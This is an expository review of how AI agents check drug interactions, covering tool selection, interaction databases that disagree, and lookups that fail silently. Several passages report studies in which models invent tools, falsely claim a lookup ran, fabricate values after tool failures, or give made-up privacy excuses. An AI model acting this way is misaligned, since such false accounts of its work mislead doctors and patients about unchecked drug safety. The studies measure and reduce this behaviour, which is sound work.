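If an agent randomly skipped 1% of drug pairs, about a quarter of eight-drug lists would have at least one unchecked pair (1 − 0.99^28, because eight drugs form 28 pairs), but only 1% of real interactions would go unchecked. An agent that skips the pairs it classifies as harmless could miss a much larger share, because it would skip the interactions it fails to recognize. None of the studies described here measures how often agents skip a pair.

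In *PRISMATIC*, Ling, Lu and Chen (2026) describe a system of cooperating agents that proposes prescriptions for patients with several diseases. They count a prescription as free of interactions only if no two of its drugs have a known interaction. Under this definition, every pair has to be checked, because a single unchecked pair can make an unsafe prescription appear to pass.

A language model asked to check every pair of drugs may skip some. *DART* (2025) describes a checker in which a language model receives summaries of Italian drug labels and is asked to rate the interaction for every pair as absent, minor, moderate or major. Software would have to compare the ratings with a full list of pairs to confirm that none is missing.

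Checking every pair of drugs can also miss harm that depends on three drugs together. For instance, adding a diuretic to ibuprofen and lisinopril further raises the risk of kidney injury. *MARD* (2026) tested its interaction predictions on 5,000 sets of three drugs by splitting each set into pairs and combining the predictions. Its average F1 score across types of interaction was 0.481 out of 1, lower than for single pairs.

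### Choosing the tool and naming its inputs

Once the names and pairs are settled, the agent still has to choose a tool and fill in its fields. Researchers could study how TxAgent does this in CURE-Bench, a 2025 competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that used TxAgent as its baseline and tested entrants on thousands of treatment questions.

Cofala, Schrader and colleagues (2025), in *MedAI*, examined TxAgent's calls during the competition and found three recurring problems:

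- The agent wrote the wrong name for an input field, then repeated the failed call.
- It chose an unsuitable tool even though the search for tools had returned a better one.
- It made calls that did not return the expected information.

They do not report how common each problem was. Software can easily detect a misnamed field because it does not fit the tool's schema. Choosing the wrong tool is harder to detect because the call is valid. An agent that requests a drug's side effects instead of its interactions receives a real label section, and nothing in the reply indicates that it is the wrong one.

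Cofala and colleagues also replaced ToolRAG, the model that finds tools for TxAgent, with other search methods. Each method returned ten candidate tools. BM25, which looks for shared words, performed poorly because each tool's description is at most two sentences long and may not contain the words in the request. Methods that compare meanings did better, and ToolRAG, which TxAgent's developers had trained on examples of correct calls, did best.

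The only change that improved on it was adding a tool for DailyMed, a US government collection of current drug labels. TxAgent's original tools return narrow pieces of a label, so a broad question may take several calls, each with another chance of error. The DailyMed tool returns the full label in one call, but the model then has much more text to read. The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from making fewer choices and how much came from having more complete or more recent labels.

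Giving a model more tools can lower its accuracy. In *CureAgent*, Xie and Zhang (2025) replaced TxAgent's library of just over 200 tools with one of more than 600, and TxAgent's accuracy on the competition's validation questions fell from 92.0% to 87.5%. The number of tools may not be the only cause, since TxAgent had been trained on the original library but not on many of the new tools. The 92.0% figure is also uncertain, because elsewhere the paper reports 73 failures on 413 validation questions, which implies an accuracy of 82%.

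Xie and Zhang tried to make tool choice more reliable by running TxAgent many times on each question and keeping the most frequent calls. They then passed the results to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote the answer. Accuracy on the final test set rose from 69.3% for TxAgent alone to 80.5% with 30 runs and three copies of Gemini. But pooling all 30 runs could discard a rare but important call. Splitting the runs into three groups, each with its own vote and its own copy of Gemini, raised accuracy to 81.4%.

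Majority voting across runs would be a poor way to choose which drug pairs to check. If only one run in 30 included ibuprofen with lisinopril, the vote would drop that pair. Keeping every pair that appeared in any run would be safer, though it would not guarantee a complete list.

### When no suitable tool exists

An agent may also lack a tool it needs. If a hospital gives it a dose calculator but no interaction database, for example, it should say that it cannot check the interaction. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this, using requests built around 296 general-purpose tools. The model had either no tools or only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

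The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, with reinforcement learning on tasks that require tools. One copy learned to call tools directly, and another learned to write out its reasoning first. They then tried two remedies on the reasoning copy. The first two columns of numbers show how often each model failed by inventing a tool, misusing the irrelevant tool or making up an answer.

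| Version of the model | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Score on tasks with suitable tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason first | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Reasoning copy, told not to use unlisted tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Reasoning copy, further trained to prefer honest answers | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

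Training made the model better at using suitable tools but much worse at recognising that it had none. These failures also rose when the researchers trained the model only on school maths problems, so practice with tools was not the only cause. Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the reasoning step. But the copy that reasoned first also learned the task far better than the other, so the difference in failures may partly reflect how much training had changed each copy.

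Larger models failed less often but showed the same pattern. Moonshot's Kimi-K2 failed on 1.0% of requests without a tool and 15.5% with an irrelevant tool. For its reasoning version, the rates were 4.4% and 21.3%. These models date from 2025, and none of the requests was about checking drug interactions.

Software can block a call to a nonexistent tool by checking the tool's name against the list of available tools, but this check cannot catch an answer that falsely reports a lookup. When asked to use a missing tool to find a restaurant's address, Qwen2.5-7B replied that it had used the tool and gave an address in "Foodville". A made-up drug interaction rating would look more believable. The program that displays the answer should therefore label it "checked against the database" only when the lookup appears in the log of executed calls, regardless of what the model wrote.

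### Letting code build the query

A system can avoid several of these errors by having the model write less. *System 1 agents* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2026) describes agents that choose from lists instead of generating tool calls as text. "System 1" is a psychology term for fast, single-step judgement.

The agent first presents a decision model with all the tools and the option "none of these", and the model gives a probability for each option. Once it has picked a tool, ordinary code reads the tool's schema and turns each field into a multiple-choice question. For a field with fixed values, the options are those values. For a name or number, the code collects candidates from the user's request and adds "not specified". If a required value is missing, the agent asks the user for it.

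The researchers compared six such agents with nine language models, each with reasoning on and off, on 1,952 requests. The 157 tools covered medical imaging and biomedical research, not drug interactions. The table compares the most accurate agent of each kind.

| Measure | System 1 agent | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right tool, or a correct refusal | 97.0% | 95.1% |
| Stated values entered correctly | 97.0% | 97.2% |
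| Whole request correct | 93.9% | 91.3% |

The language models and the System 1 agents were close in accuracy, but the language models sometimes invented values. Depending on the model, between 5.5% and 19.7% of their calls contained a value that the user had never given, mostly technical settings and file paths. The System 1 agents made no such calls because their design prevents them.

On 174 further requests that lacked a required value, the System 1 agents correctly identified what was missing in 86% to 94%. The language models handled at most 5.7% correctly, and the most accurate one invented the missing value in 27.6%. The language models were not instructed to ask for missing information, so a better prompt might narrow this gap.

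A value from the user's request can still be wrong. In a few cases, the System 1 agents filled a missing field with a value that belonged elsewhere. For a name field, the code offers phrases of up to three words from the request, so it could offer "her blood thinner" as a drug name. The language models also did better with some biomedical databases that rely on identifiers. A drug checker built this way would still need to resolve drug names, using candidates from the patient's record as well as the request.

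A few lines of code can list the drug pairs, which Tzanis and Klontzas's method does not do. In the sketch below, `resolve` stands for the whole name-resolution step, including any use of a model.

```python
from itertools import combinations

ingredients, unresolved = resolve(medication_list)
results = {}

if unresolved:
    ask_user(unresolved)
else:
    for a, b in combinations(ingredients, 2):
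        results[a, b] = check_interactions([a, b])
```

For a given list of eight ingredients, the loop always makes the same 28 queries, one per pair, regardless of what a model would output about metformin or lisinopril. A hospital can therefore test it once and audit it later. The code stops if it cannot resolve a name, because a missing drug does more damage than a missing pair. Dropping one of eight drugs removes seven pairs, a quarter of the total. A wrong name makes the results for the same seven pairs unreliable, and the code cannot detect the error.

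An agent that writes its own queries can handle situations that fixed code handles only if its programmer foresaw them. The agent can search the record for the blood thinner, notice that a doctor's note mentions a herbal remedy, or look up the patient's kidney function after reading the first reply. Fixed code that checks every pair also returns every minor entry in the database, which can overwhelm the doctor with alerts unless a later step filters them.

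The two approaches can work together. A model can interpret the list and propose names, the doctor can confirm the uncertain ones, and code can then query every pair. The agent can make additional calls but cannot cancel the required ones. If an existing agent chooses its own pairs, software can compare its log with the full list of pairs and run the missing queries. In the earlier example, it would add ten queries to the agent's 18, including the one for ibuprofen and lisinopril.

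## What interaction databases contain, omit and disagree about

A program that checks all 28 pairs on an eight-drug list can still miss an interaction, because a correct query returns only what the database's editors chose to include. Editors at different publishers read much of the same literature but apply different rules for deciding what counts as an interaction and how serious it is.

### How editors write an entry

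Merative's *Micromedex Editorial Process* describes three steps. Staff monitor the medical literature and regulators' decisions, judge whether a finding matters clinically, and write the entry. Merative's *Micromedex solutions drug interactions policy* sets out the rules for the second step. A pair qualifies if the combination is contraindicated, or if a source document names the drugs and gives advice a clinician can act on. Otherwise, the published evidence has to include one of the following:

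- a study of at least six people
- a study in living subjects that uses drugs with a well-established effect on the enzyme in question
- case reports that score 5 or more on the Drug Interaction Probability Scale, which estimates how likely it is that the interaction caused the harm.

Two drugs that add to each other's side effects qualify only if they meet one of these rules or belong to one of five groups: anticoagulants, drugs that lower blood sugar, drugs that slow breathing, drugs that prolong the QT interval, and drugs that can cause serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of the signalling chemical serotonin. Drugs that can damage the kidneys are not one of the groups, so ibuprofen with lisinopril would have to qualify another way, such as through a human study.

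Micromedex's editors do not create an entry if the only evidence comes from test tubes or animals, or if the effect occurs only outside normal doses. They also leave out negative findings. A drug pair without an entry may therefore have been studied and found harmless, or never studied at all. The New Zealand Formulary rates harmless pairs "Nothing expected", according to bpacnz.

Other publishers accept weaker evidence. Natural Medicines, a database of supplements, includes a grade D in its *Stop-light Rating System* for anecdotes, laboratory and animal studies, and theory. Merative also cites an expert group's advice that databases need not follow a drug label that conflicts with the evidence. An agent that reads labels, such as TxAgent, may therefore contradict one that queries Micromedex, even if both report their sources accurately.

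Database publishers can change their rules for classifying drugs. Wolters Kluwer (2019) describes new criteria for grouping drugs by their risk of prolonging the QT interval. For instance, a drug can enter the moderate-risk group if at least ten reported cases involve marked prolongation or a dangerous heart rhythm called torsades de pointes. The company calls the new criteria a substantial change from its earlier classification, so a drug's group could change without any new evidence about the drug.

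### What the ratings measure

Some scales rate the possible harm and others rate what the clinician should do. *Countrywide prevalence of critical drug interactions in Hungarian outpatients* examined five sources and found that only Lexicomp (now Lexidrug) rates the two separately. A combination that could be fatal but is easy to manage with regular blood tests belongs near the top of a scale of harm but in the middle of a scale of action.

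Databases can use the same word for different levels of evidence. In *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources*, Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues (2022) give the definitions used by Micromedex and the British National Formulary (BNF). In the BNF, "theoretical" evidence is a prediction, perhaps based on laboratory work or similar drugs. In Micromedex, according to the paper, it means the documentation strongly suggests an interaction but well-controlled studies are lacking. About 71% of Micromedex entries had this grade, and only 9% had the highest one, which requires controlled studies. If a language model repeats Micromedex's "theoretical" without naming the source, readers could mistake a strongly supported interaction for a mere prediction.

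### How little the databases overlap

Kontsioti and colleagues compared the full contents of the BNF, Micromedex and the Thesaurus, a list maintained by the French medicines agency. Together, the three listed 121,351 interacting drug pairs. Only 5.7% of these appeared in all three, and 78% appeared in just one.

The sources differ partly because they cover different drugs. The BNF and the Thesaurus cover medicines licensed in their own countries, while Micromedex lists about twice as many ingredients as either. But when Kontsioti and colleagues kept only the ingredients that all three shared, 56% of the remaining pairs still appeared in only one source. They suggest that commercial publishers may include more pairs to protect themselves from lawsuits over omissions. Interactions rated critical were more likely to appear in several sources.

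In *Assessing Consistency of Drug-Drug Interaction-Related Information Across Various Drug Information Resources* (2021), Shariff, Sridhar and colleagues checked eight resources for 50 drug pairs common in the United Arab Emirates. One resource listed 17 pairs as interacting and another listed 44. Only two pairs, ketoconazole with simvastatin and glyceryl trinitrate with sildenafil, were rated severe in all eight.

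The eight resources differed widely on combining captopril, a blood pressure drug, with digoxin, a heart drug whose toxic dose is close to its effective dose. Five listed captopril as raising digoxin levels, with severity ratings from mild to severe. The other three listed no interaction. Two of the eight were textbooks from 2010 and 2014, so some of the disagreement in the study may reflect the age of those books.

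### Measuring agreement with kappa

Two databases can agree often by chance, especially if both give most pairs the same rating. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of pairs on which the databases agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. The invented example below covers 100 pairs.

| | Database B: avoid | Database B: monitor | Total |
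|---|---|---|---|
| Database A: avoid | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Database A: monitor | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The databases agree on 70 pairs, so p_o is 0.70. By chance, both would advise "avoid" for 6% of pairs (0.30 × 0.20) and "monitor" for 56% (0.70 × 0.80), so p_e is 0.62. Kappa is then 0.08 / 0.38, or 0.21. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. On a widely used scale, values up to 0.20 count as slight agreement and values from 0.21 to 0.40 as fair. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two databases.

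Four more studies used kappa to compare severity ratings:

- Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, checked 130 real prescriptions in Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com.
- Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Potential drug-drug interaction risks of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors in outpatients*, compared Micromedex and Lexicomp on a common class of antidepressants.
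- Yaowaluk, Tangpanithandee and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance in Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts for Antidotes*, compared Micromedex and WebMD on 50 common medicines and 38 antidotes.
- Phan, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions*, compared four databases on herbal medicines used by patients in Vietnam.

| Study | Databases | Pairs compared | Kappa for severity |
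|---|---|---|---|
| Shariff and colleagues | 8 | 50 | 0.17 |
| Shareef and colleagues | 3 | 107 | 0.16 |
| Xu and colleagues | 2 | 32 | 0.03 |
| Phan and colleagues | 4 | 120 | −0.07 |
| Yaowaluk and colleagues | 2 | 154 | −0.13 |

Agreement was slight at best, but the negative values overstate the disagreement because Phan et al. and Yaowaluk et al. counted only pairs that at least one database flagged. This excludes the pairs that all the databases treat as harmless, which are also agreements.

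In the antidote study, measured agreement depends heavily on whether the pairs that neither database flagged are counted. Micromedex flagged 100 pairs and WebMD flagged 118, for a total of 154 different pairs, so both flagged 64. On the simpler question of whether two drugs interact at all, these 154 pairs give a kappa of −0.39. But 50 medicines and 38 antidotes form 1,900 pairs, and neither database flagged the other 1,746. Including those raises kappa to 0.56, or moderate agreement. The databases mostly agree on which pairs to leave unflagged, but when one flags a pair, the other often does not.

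(The herbal study's counts also conflict. It reports that 0.7% of interactions appeared in all four databases, but the numbers of pairs found in each database add up to exactly 120, which would leave no overlap at all.)

The low value in Xu and colleagues' study has a different cause. Micromedex rated 98.8% of the interactions it found as "major". The two databases gave the same rating to 5 of the 32 pairs they both listed, and Micromedex rated the other 27 more severely. Within this group of drugs, a "major" rating from Micromedex does little to help a doctor tell a dangerous combination from a milder one.

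Kappa also cannot show which database is right. None of these studies compared the ratings with what happened to patients.

### One lookup, three kinds of advice

Of the 1,143 interacting pairs that Shareef and colleagues found, only 107 appeared in all three databases. The table shows the ratings and advice for four of these.

| Pair | Micromedex | Lexicomp | Drugs.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amiodarone, clopidogrel | Major, avoid | Minor, no action | Moderate, monitor |
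| Atorvastatin, dabigatran | Major, avoid | Minor, no action | Minor, no action |
| Apixaban, diltiazem | Major, use with caution | Major, monitor | Moderate, monitor |
| Atenolol, calcium carbonate | Minor, avoid | Minor, no action | Moderate, adjust dosing interval |

An agent could look up the interaction between amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug, and clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots, and accurately report any of three different recommendations, depending on the database. Micromedex and Lexicomp both grade the evidence for this interaction as fair, so the recommendations probably differ because the editors interpret the evidence differently.

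Some of the disagreement may come from the researchers' own categories. "Avoid" is an odd recommendation for a minor interaction such as atenolol with calcium carbonate. The original advice may have been to avoid swallowing the two at the same time, which would be close to Drugs.com's recommendation. Shareef and colleagues acknowledge that translating the databases' terms into shared categories could affect the measured agreement.

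A model's measured accuracy therefore depends on which database supplies the correct answers. A model that labeled all 107 shared pairs as major would score 61% against Micromedex, 22% against Drugs.com and 16% against Lexicomp. On the 32 antidepressant pairs, an agent that copied Lexicomp's ratings perfectly would score 16% against Micromedex.

This also affects how to read the earlier tests of models without tools. Most of GPT-5's alerts for intensive-care patients were false by UpToDate's ratings, which come from Lexicomp, but more of them might have been correct by Micromedex's. The models that Blotske and colleagues tested were poor at judging Lexidrug's ratings. They may have learned from text that uses several incompatible scales, so some of their errors could come from confusing the sources rather than from not knowing the drugs.

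### What the databases leave out

New uses of drugs quickly expose gaps in interaction databases. *Potential Psychotropic and COVID-19 Drug Interactions* tested six resources on 181 interactions of moderate or severe clinical significance between psychiatric medicines and drugs used for COVID-19. The most complete resource listed 79% of them and the least complete 39%.

Whole drugs can be missing too. *Concomitant Administration of Psychotropic and Prostate Cancer Drugs* found that Drugs.com did not index 43 of the psychiatric drugs in the study. Among the most important of these was tiapride, which doctors use to treat alcohol withdrawal. Kontsioti and colleagues found that the Thesaurus had no interaction entries for the epilepsy drug levetiracetam and that Micromedex had none for the antihistamine rupatadine.

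Coverage is also poor for substances that doctors do not prescribe. In *Evaluation of drug information resources*, the best of seven resources had entries for only 43% of 159 interactions between medicines and drugs of abuse. Phan and colleagues found that some local plants that patients used were missing from all four of their databases. Nearly half of the 658 patients took herbal medicines, and 96% of those who did had not told their healthcare providers. An herb may therefore be missing from both the patient's medication list and the database.

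The entry for a combination product can omit the interactions of one of its ingredients. Pharmaceutical Press' *BNF Interactions* (2019) warned that its printed entry for co-trimoxazole, an antibiotic that contains trimethoprim and sulfamethoxazole, did not include the interactions of trimethoprim. Readers had to look up both ingredients. An agent that searched such a source only for "co-trimoxazole" would find an entry and could easily mistake it for a complete one.

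Databases of drug pairs also have no natural place for harm that requires three drugs.

Patient factors are another weak point. Micromedex's rules exclude interactions caused by a disease, and a single severity rating can hide conditions that apply to only some patients. Xu and colleagues list a patient who took the antidepressant paroxetine and received intravenous potassium chloride. Micromedex rated the pair as contraindicated because of gut irritation, while Lexicomp rated it as minor. Micromedex's warning makes sense for potassium tablets, which can damage the gut if they stay in one place, but probably not for an infusion. The dependencies in Lexidrug's entries can help, but only if the agent knows and uses the relevant facts about the patient.

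### Signals from side-effect reports

Some research systems replace edited entries with statistics from spontaneous reports, in which doctors, patients and companies tell a regulator about suspected side effects. TwoSIDES, a dataset that Tatonetti and colleagues published in 2012, contains signals of this kind for pairs of drugs. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

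Among reports that name both drugs, a is the number that mention the side effect and b is the number that do not. The values c and d are the same counts for all other reports.

For example, suppose 1,000 reports name both warfarin and a second drug, and 50 of them (5%) mention bleeding. If 1% of all other reports mention bleeding, the ratio is 5. Warfarin causes bleeding by itself, so even a ratio this high may not signal an interaction. If 5% of the reports that name warfarin without the second drug also mention bleeding, the second drug has added nothing to the rate. The reports also cannot show how often the harm occurs, because nobody counts the patients who took both drugs without a problem.

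Such signals can help researchers find interactions that editors have missed, but they are weaker evidence than the human studies in Micromedex's policy. *IngMamba* (Fan, Li and Zhu, 2026) uses TwoSIDES to train a system that recommends medicines for intensive-care patients. It converts the signals between ingredients into signals between drug classes, marking a whole class if even one of its ingredients interacts. All statins fall into the same class, so the training signal does not distinguish simvastatin, which clarithromycin rules out, from fluvastatin, which it does not. A separate evaluation does check individual ingredients.

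Datasets built to train language software need similar caution. The DDI Corpus labels whether a sentence describes an interaction between two drugs it names. It lists warfarin and its brand name Coumadin as having no relation, which can be right because a sentence that merely gives both names for one drug does not describe an interaction. The label becomes an error if a developer treats the corpus as a drug reference, because the system would then have no basis for warning a patient who was taking the same anticoagulant under both names.

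### Licences, updates and a lost free service

Edited interaction databases are costly to maintain, and many require a subscription, which limits who can use and check them. Kontsioti and colleagues could not include Lexicomp, Medscape or Stockley's Drug Interactions in their comparison because they lacked a subscription or the terms of use prohibited the analysis.

The free interaction service in RxNav drew on DrugBank's dataset and on a published list of high-priority interactions supplemented with drugs known to cause torsades de pointes. The National Library of Medicine ended the service in January 2024, six months after announcing its withdrawal. The underlying sources may still be available, according to the library's help page. The programming services the library currently lists cover drug names and classes but not interactions. A developer can still use these services to resolve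 "Coumadin" to warfarin, but needs another source to check warfarin against ibuprofen.

Drug labels remain free. AltexSoft's *Drug data APIs* explains that manufacturers submit them electronically to the FDA, which passes them to the National Library of Medicine. An agent that relies on labels avoids the licence fee but has to do the work of an interaction database's editors itself.

Sources also change at different speeds. The French Thesaurus appears once a year. Its 2019 edition gave paroxetine with the painkiller tramadol the lowest of four ratings, although the BNF rated the combination severe and Micromedex major. The 2020 edition raised the rating to "not recommended", the second highest, so an answer that matched the 2019 edition would have contradicted the 2020 edition.

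Lexicomp and Medscape change continuously and have no version numbers, according to *Potentially Clinically Relevant Drug–Drug Interactions in Oncology Patients Receiving Chronic Opioid Therapy*, which therefore gives the dates of its searches, July 11 to 16, 2026. An agent should also record the date of each search and save the data returned, because a later search may not return the entry the doctor acted on.

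### Reporting a disagreement

An agent with access to several databases needs a rule for combining them. The simplest rules give very different results on the 1,143 pairs in Shareef and colleagues' study:

| Report an interaction if it appears in | Pairs reported |
|---|---|
| Any of the three databases | 1,143 |
| Lexicomp | 582 |
| At least two databases | 344 |
| All three databases | 107 |

Reporting every pair that any of the three databases lists would produce almost twice as many alerts as Lexicomp alone, and many of the extra alerts might not matter clinically. Requiring all three to agree would hide more than nine in ten pairs, including any serious interaction that one database lacks. A majority vote could count the same evidence twice, because two databases may rely on the same case report.

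Letting a language model choose between conflicting ratings may also lead to more warnings. Yaowaluk and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the ratings from Micromedex and WebMD for 19 interactions and asked them to reconcile the differences. The models usually chose the more severe rating. The test was narrow because both databases classed all 19 interactions as severe, and a typical disagreement was between "contraindicated" and "major". It does not show what the models would do if one database listed a combination as one to avoid and another listed it as needing no action.

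When databases disagree, the agent could report the disagreement. For amiodarone with clopidogrel, it could tell the doctor that Micromedex advises against the combination, Drugs.com recommends monitoring and Lexicomp recommends no action. It could add that the two databases that grade the evidence both rate it as fair. It should keep each database's wording, because converting the ratings to a shared scale can create or hide differences. It could also name facts that might settle the question for the patient, such as the dose or kidney function, if the entries mention them.

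Reporting every difference would overwhelm the doctor. All three databases gave the same kind of advice for only 35 of the 107 shared pairs, so an agent would report a disagreement for about two-thirds of the pairs. Ordinary code could compare the advice and highlight a conflict only when it would change the doctor's next step, such as "avoid" in one database and "no action" in another. The smaller differences could stay in an expandable list. None of these studies tested an agent that reports disagreements to clinicians, so it is still unclear how well this would work.

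Many hospitals will have a licence for only one database. Their agent cannot detect disagreements between databases, but it can still name the one it searched and the date of the search. If it reports that "Lexicomp lists no interaction between captopril and digoxin", the doctor can check that claim elsewhere. The lookup does not support the broader claim that the two drugs do not interact, which five of the eight resources in Shariff and colleagues' comparison contradict.

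## Lookups that fail or return nothing usable

An agent that reports "Lexicomp lists no interaction between captopril and digoxin" is right only if the lookup worked. If the agent misspelled captopril or the connection failed, the lookup may also have returned an empty list, and the report would read the same.

### What an empty result can mean

When the fictional interaction tool finds nothing, it returns this payload:

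```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "structuredContent": {
    "interactions": [],
    "total_results": 0
  },
  "isError": false
}
```

The database's editors may have reviewed the pair and recorded no interaction, or they may never have reviewed it. The database may not have recognised one of the names. Or the query may have failed, and a program between the database and the model replaced the error with an empty list. A better tool would return a different payload in each case, as in these invented examples:

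| What happened | Payload | What the model can tell the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Editors recorded no interaction | `{"status": "none_listed", "interactions": []}` | The database, by name, lists no interaction between lisinopril and levothyroxine |
| Editors never reviewed the pair | `{"status": "not_reviewed", "interactions": null}` | The database has no assessment of mavorixafor with clarithromycin |
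| The database did not recognise a drug | `{"status": "unknown_drug", "unresolved": ["simvastatn"], "interactions": null}` | The check did not run because the database has no drug called "simvastatn" |
| The query failed | `{"status": "error", "reason": "timeout", "interactions": null}` | The lookup failed and the pair is unchecked |

The empty brackets mean that there are zero interactions, while `null` means that there is no value at all.

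"No interaction found" is safe to report only when the database has reviewed the pair and found no interaction, and only with the database's name, because another database may list the pair. If the database has not reviewed the pair, the drugs may still interact dangerously. For instance, a database that had not yet reviewed mavorixafor would return nothing for its combination with clarithromycin, although the two probably interact through the enzyme CYP3A4. Micromedex leaves out negative findings, so a tool built on it could not distinguish between these two cases and could report only that there is no entry.

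Glama's *MedData MCP Server* lists a tool that checks two to ten drugs or supplements for interactions. According to its description, an empty result means that the tool's sources contain no record of an interaction, not that the combination is safe. The description does not cover what happens if the tool fails to recognise a name.

Broken lookups are hard to notice because "no interaction" is usually the right answer. If 10% of the pairs that doctors ask about interact, a broken database that always returns an empty list is still right about the other 90%. Software can test for this by regularly querying a pair that must have an entry, such as clarithromycin with simvastatin. If that query returns nothing, the lookup is broken. The test would not catch a misspelled name in the next query, so each response should also list the drugs the database recognised.

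### How errors turn into empty results

Programmers often replace errors with empty results so that one failed request does not crash the whole program. SharedContext's *openfda api*, a set of notes for developers, includes sample code for the FDA's public data service. The code returns an empty list and a total of 0 when the service finds no match, and the same list and total plus an error field when the server fails. If a program passes only the list to the model, the model receives the same input in both cases. RDocumentation describes a function for downloading drug labels that returns NULL both when a request fails and when nothing matches, with the explanation in a separate message.

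A service can also disappear, as the National Library of Medicine's interaction service did. SharedContext's *rxnorm api* warns developers that the service's old addresses now return "Not found". An old program that treats this reply as "no interaction found" would report every pair of drugs as safe to combine.

A lookup can return nothing because the information is under another heading. Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.openfda_tool* documents a case in ToolUniverse, the tool collection first built for TxAgent. Drug labels in the format introduced in 2006 usually put safety information under "warnings and cautions", while older labels use "warnings". In August 2026, 43,486 labels had the newer section but not the older one. A tool that requested "warnings" from one of these labels received nothing but still reported success.

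One such label is for Giapreza, a drug that raises blood pressure. Its "warnings" field is empty, although the label warns of dangerous blood clots under the newer heading. The code now adds the related section under that section's own name. It does the same for drug interactions, looking for warnings and precautions if a label has no interaction section.

Commercial data services often accept faulty queries without reporting an error. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sent altered queries to live services from 27 vendors, though it did not test drug interactions. One service for finding business contacts returned 28,417 records for the job level `vp` and none for `vice_president`, and reported success both times. When a field's schema defined the permitted values or format, all 111 faulty queries produced an error. When only the field's written description defined them, 44 of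 61 faulty queries failed without an error.

The researchers also gave such tools to twelve language models. In 41% of the 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the model told the user that nothing existed, and in 12% it invented a figure. In eleven runs the model tried another search term, but it never found the right one. One field had at least 17 accepted values, but its description gave only one as an example, and the models chose an unaccepted value in all 88 attempts. When the schema listed the accepted values, the models made this error in none of 89 attempts.

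A drug agent could make the same mistake by asking for "contraindicated" interactions in a database that calls them "X". Every patient's list would come back clear. Putting the ratings in the schema, or searching without a severity filter, would prevent this. (The researchers are affiliated with Monid, the company whose service relayed the queries, and they tested only vendors available through it.)

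*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) examines similar problems in 15 biology databases that agents can query through ToolUniverse. The researchers confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases. Of these failures, 52 arose in the databases' own interfaces and 25 in the ToolUniverse code around them. The agent generally reported obvious failures, such as refused access, but often did not mention that a result might be incomplete. These figures do not give a general failure rate, because the researchers tested suspected problems that a language model had picked out.

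### Signalled and unsignalled failures

A failed lookup is signalled if it produces an error, such as a timeout, and unsignalled if the reply is marked as successful but holds no usable answer. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the signal matters.

One study used 1,024 test items covering 16 fictional computer systems and eight types of failure. Each item asks for an exact value, such as a bank balance or a patient's latest haemoglobin result. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had to call a lookup tool, which returned an unusable payload, and the same one again if the model retried the item. Because the accounts and patients were fictional, the model could not know the value from its training, so the only honest response was to report that the lookup had failed.

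A larger Gemini model classified the replies. It counted replies as dishonest if they stated a value that the payload did not support or blamed a rule or limitation that did not exist. The label describes only the reply, not any intent behind it. In 336 items, the question fell outside the tool's stated purpose, so a refusal on those grounds was true. The main results use the other 688 items, 86 for each type of failure.

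| Failure | Status in the payload | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | error | 0% |
| Server error | error | 0% |
| Reply cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Required field missing | ok | 14.0% |
| Value outdated or unavailable | ok | 18.6% |
| Value corrupted, for example `#Zx!!` | ok | 23.3% |
| Value replaced by `[REDACTED]` | ok | 45.3% |

Overall, 97 of the 688 replies (14.10%) were dishonest. The prompt in this test told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Without that instruction the rate was still 10.17%, so the instruction alone does not explain the problem. Sethi and colleagues also examined the standard prompts of nine software frameworks for building agents, and none covered what to do when a tool fails.

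The 8.1% for empty results probably understates the danger in interaction checking. Many pairs of drugs have no interaction, so an empty list looks like a valid answer, whereas a bank account lookup that returns no balance looks wrong.

Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, found a much higher rate with four older models and four kinds of empty, malformed or incomplete payload. The models treated the payload as a real finding in 56.6% of 396 replies. This figure depends heavily on wording, because Singh's classification counts "there is no profile data available" as a false finding but "I was unable to retrieve the profile" as honest. Most users would hardly notice the difference, but for drug interactions, "there are none" and "I could not check" call for different actions.

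Singh then added a sentence about privacy and data security to the model's instructions. False excuses based on policy or privacy rose from 1 in 396 replies to 15 in 380, and nine of the 15 involved medical records. In one case, the tool returned nothing usable, and the model refused to give a patient's allergy history on privacy grounds. A doctor who believed this excuse might ask for permission to see the record instead of reporting the fault.

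### A status line before the answer

Sethi and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by adding a short instruction to the prompt. The model had to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering. The instruction defined failures to include errors, empty results, hidden or unreadable values, and data in the wrong form.

Dishonest replies fell from 97 to 6 of the 688 (14.10% to 0.87%). The addition improved 92 replies and made one worse. A plain instruction to check the payload, without a status line, left 6.54% of replies dishonest. The researchers conclude that the model needs an explicit alternative to giving an answer.

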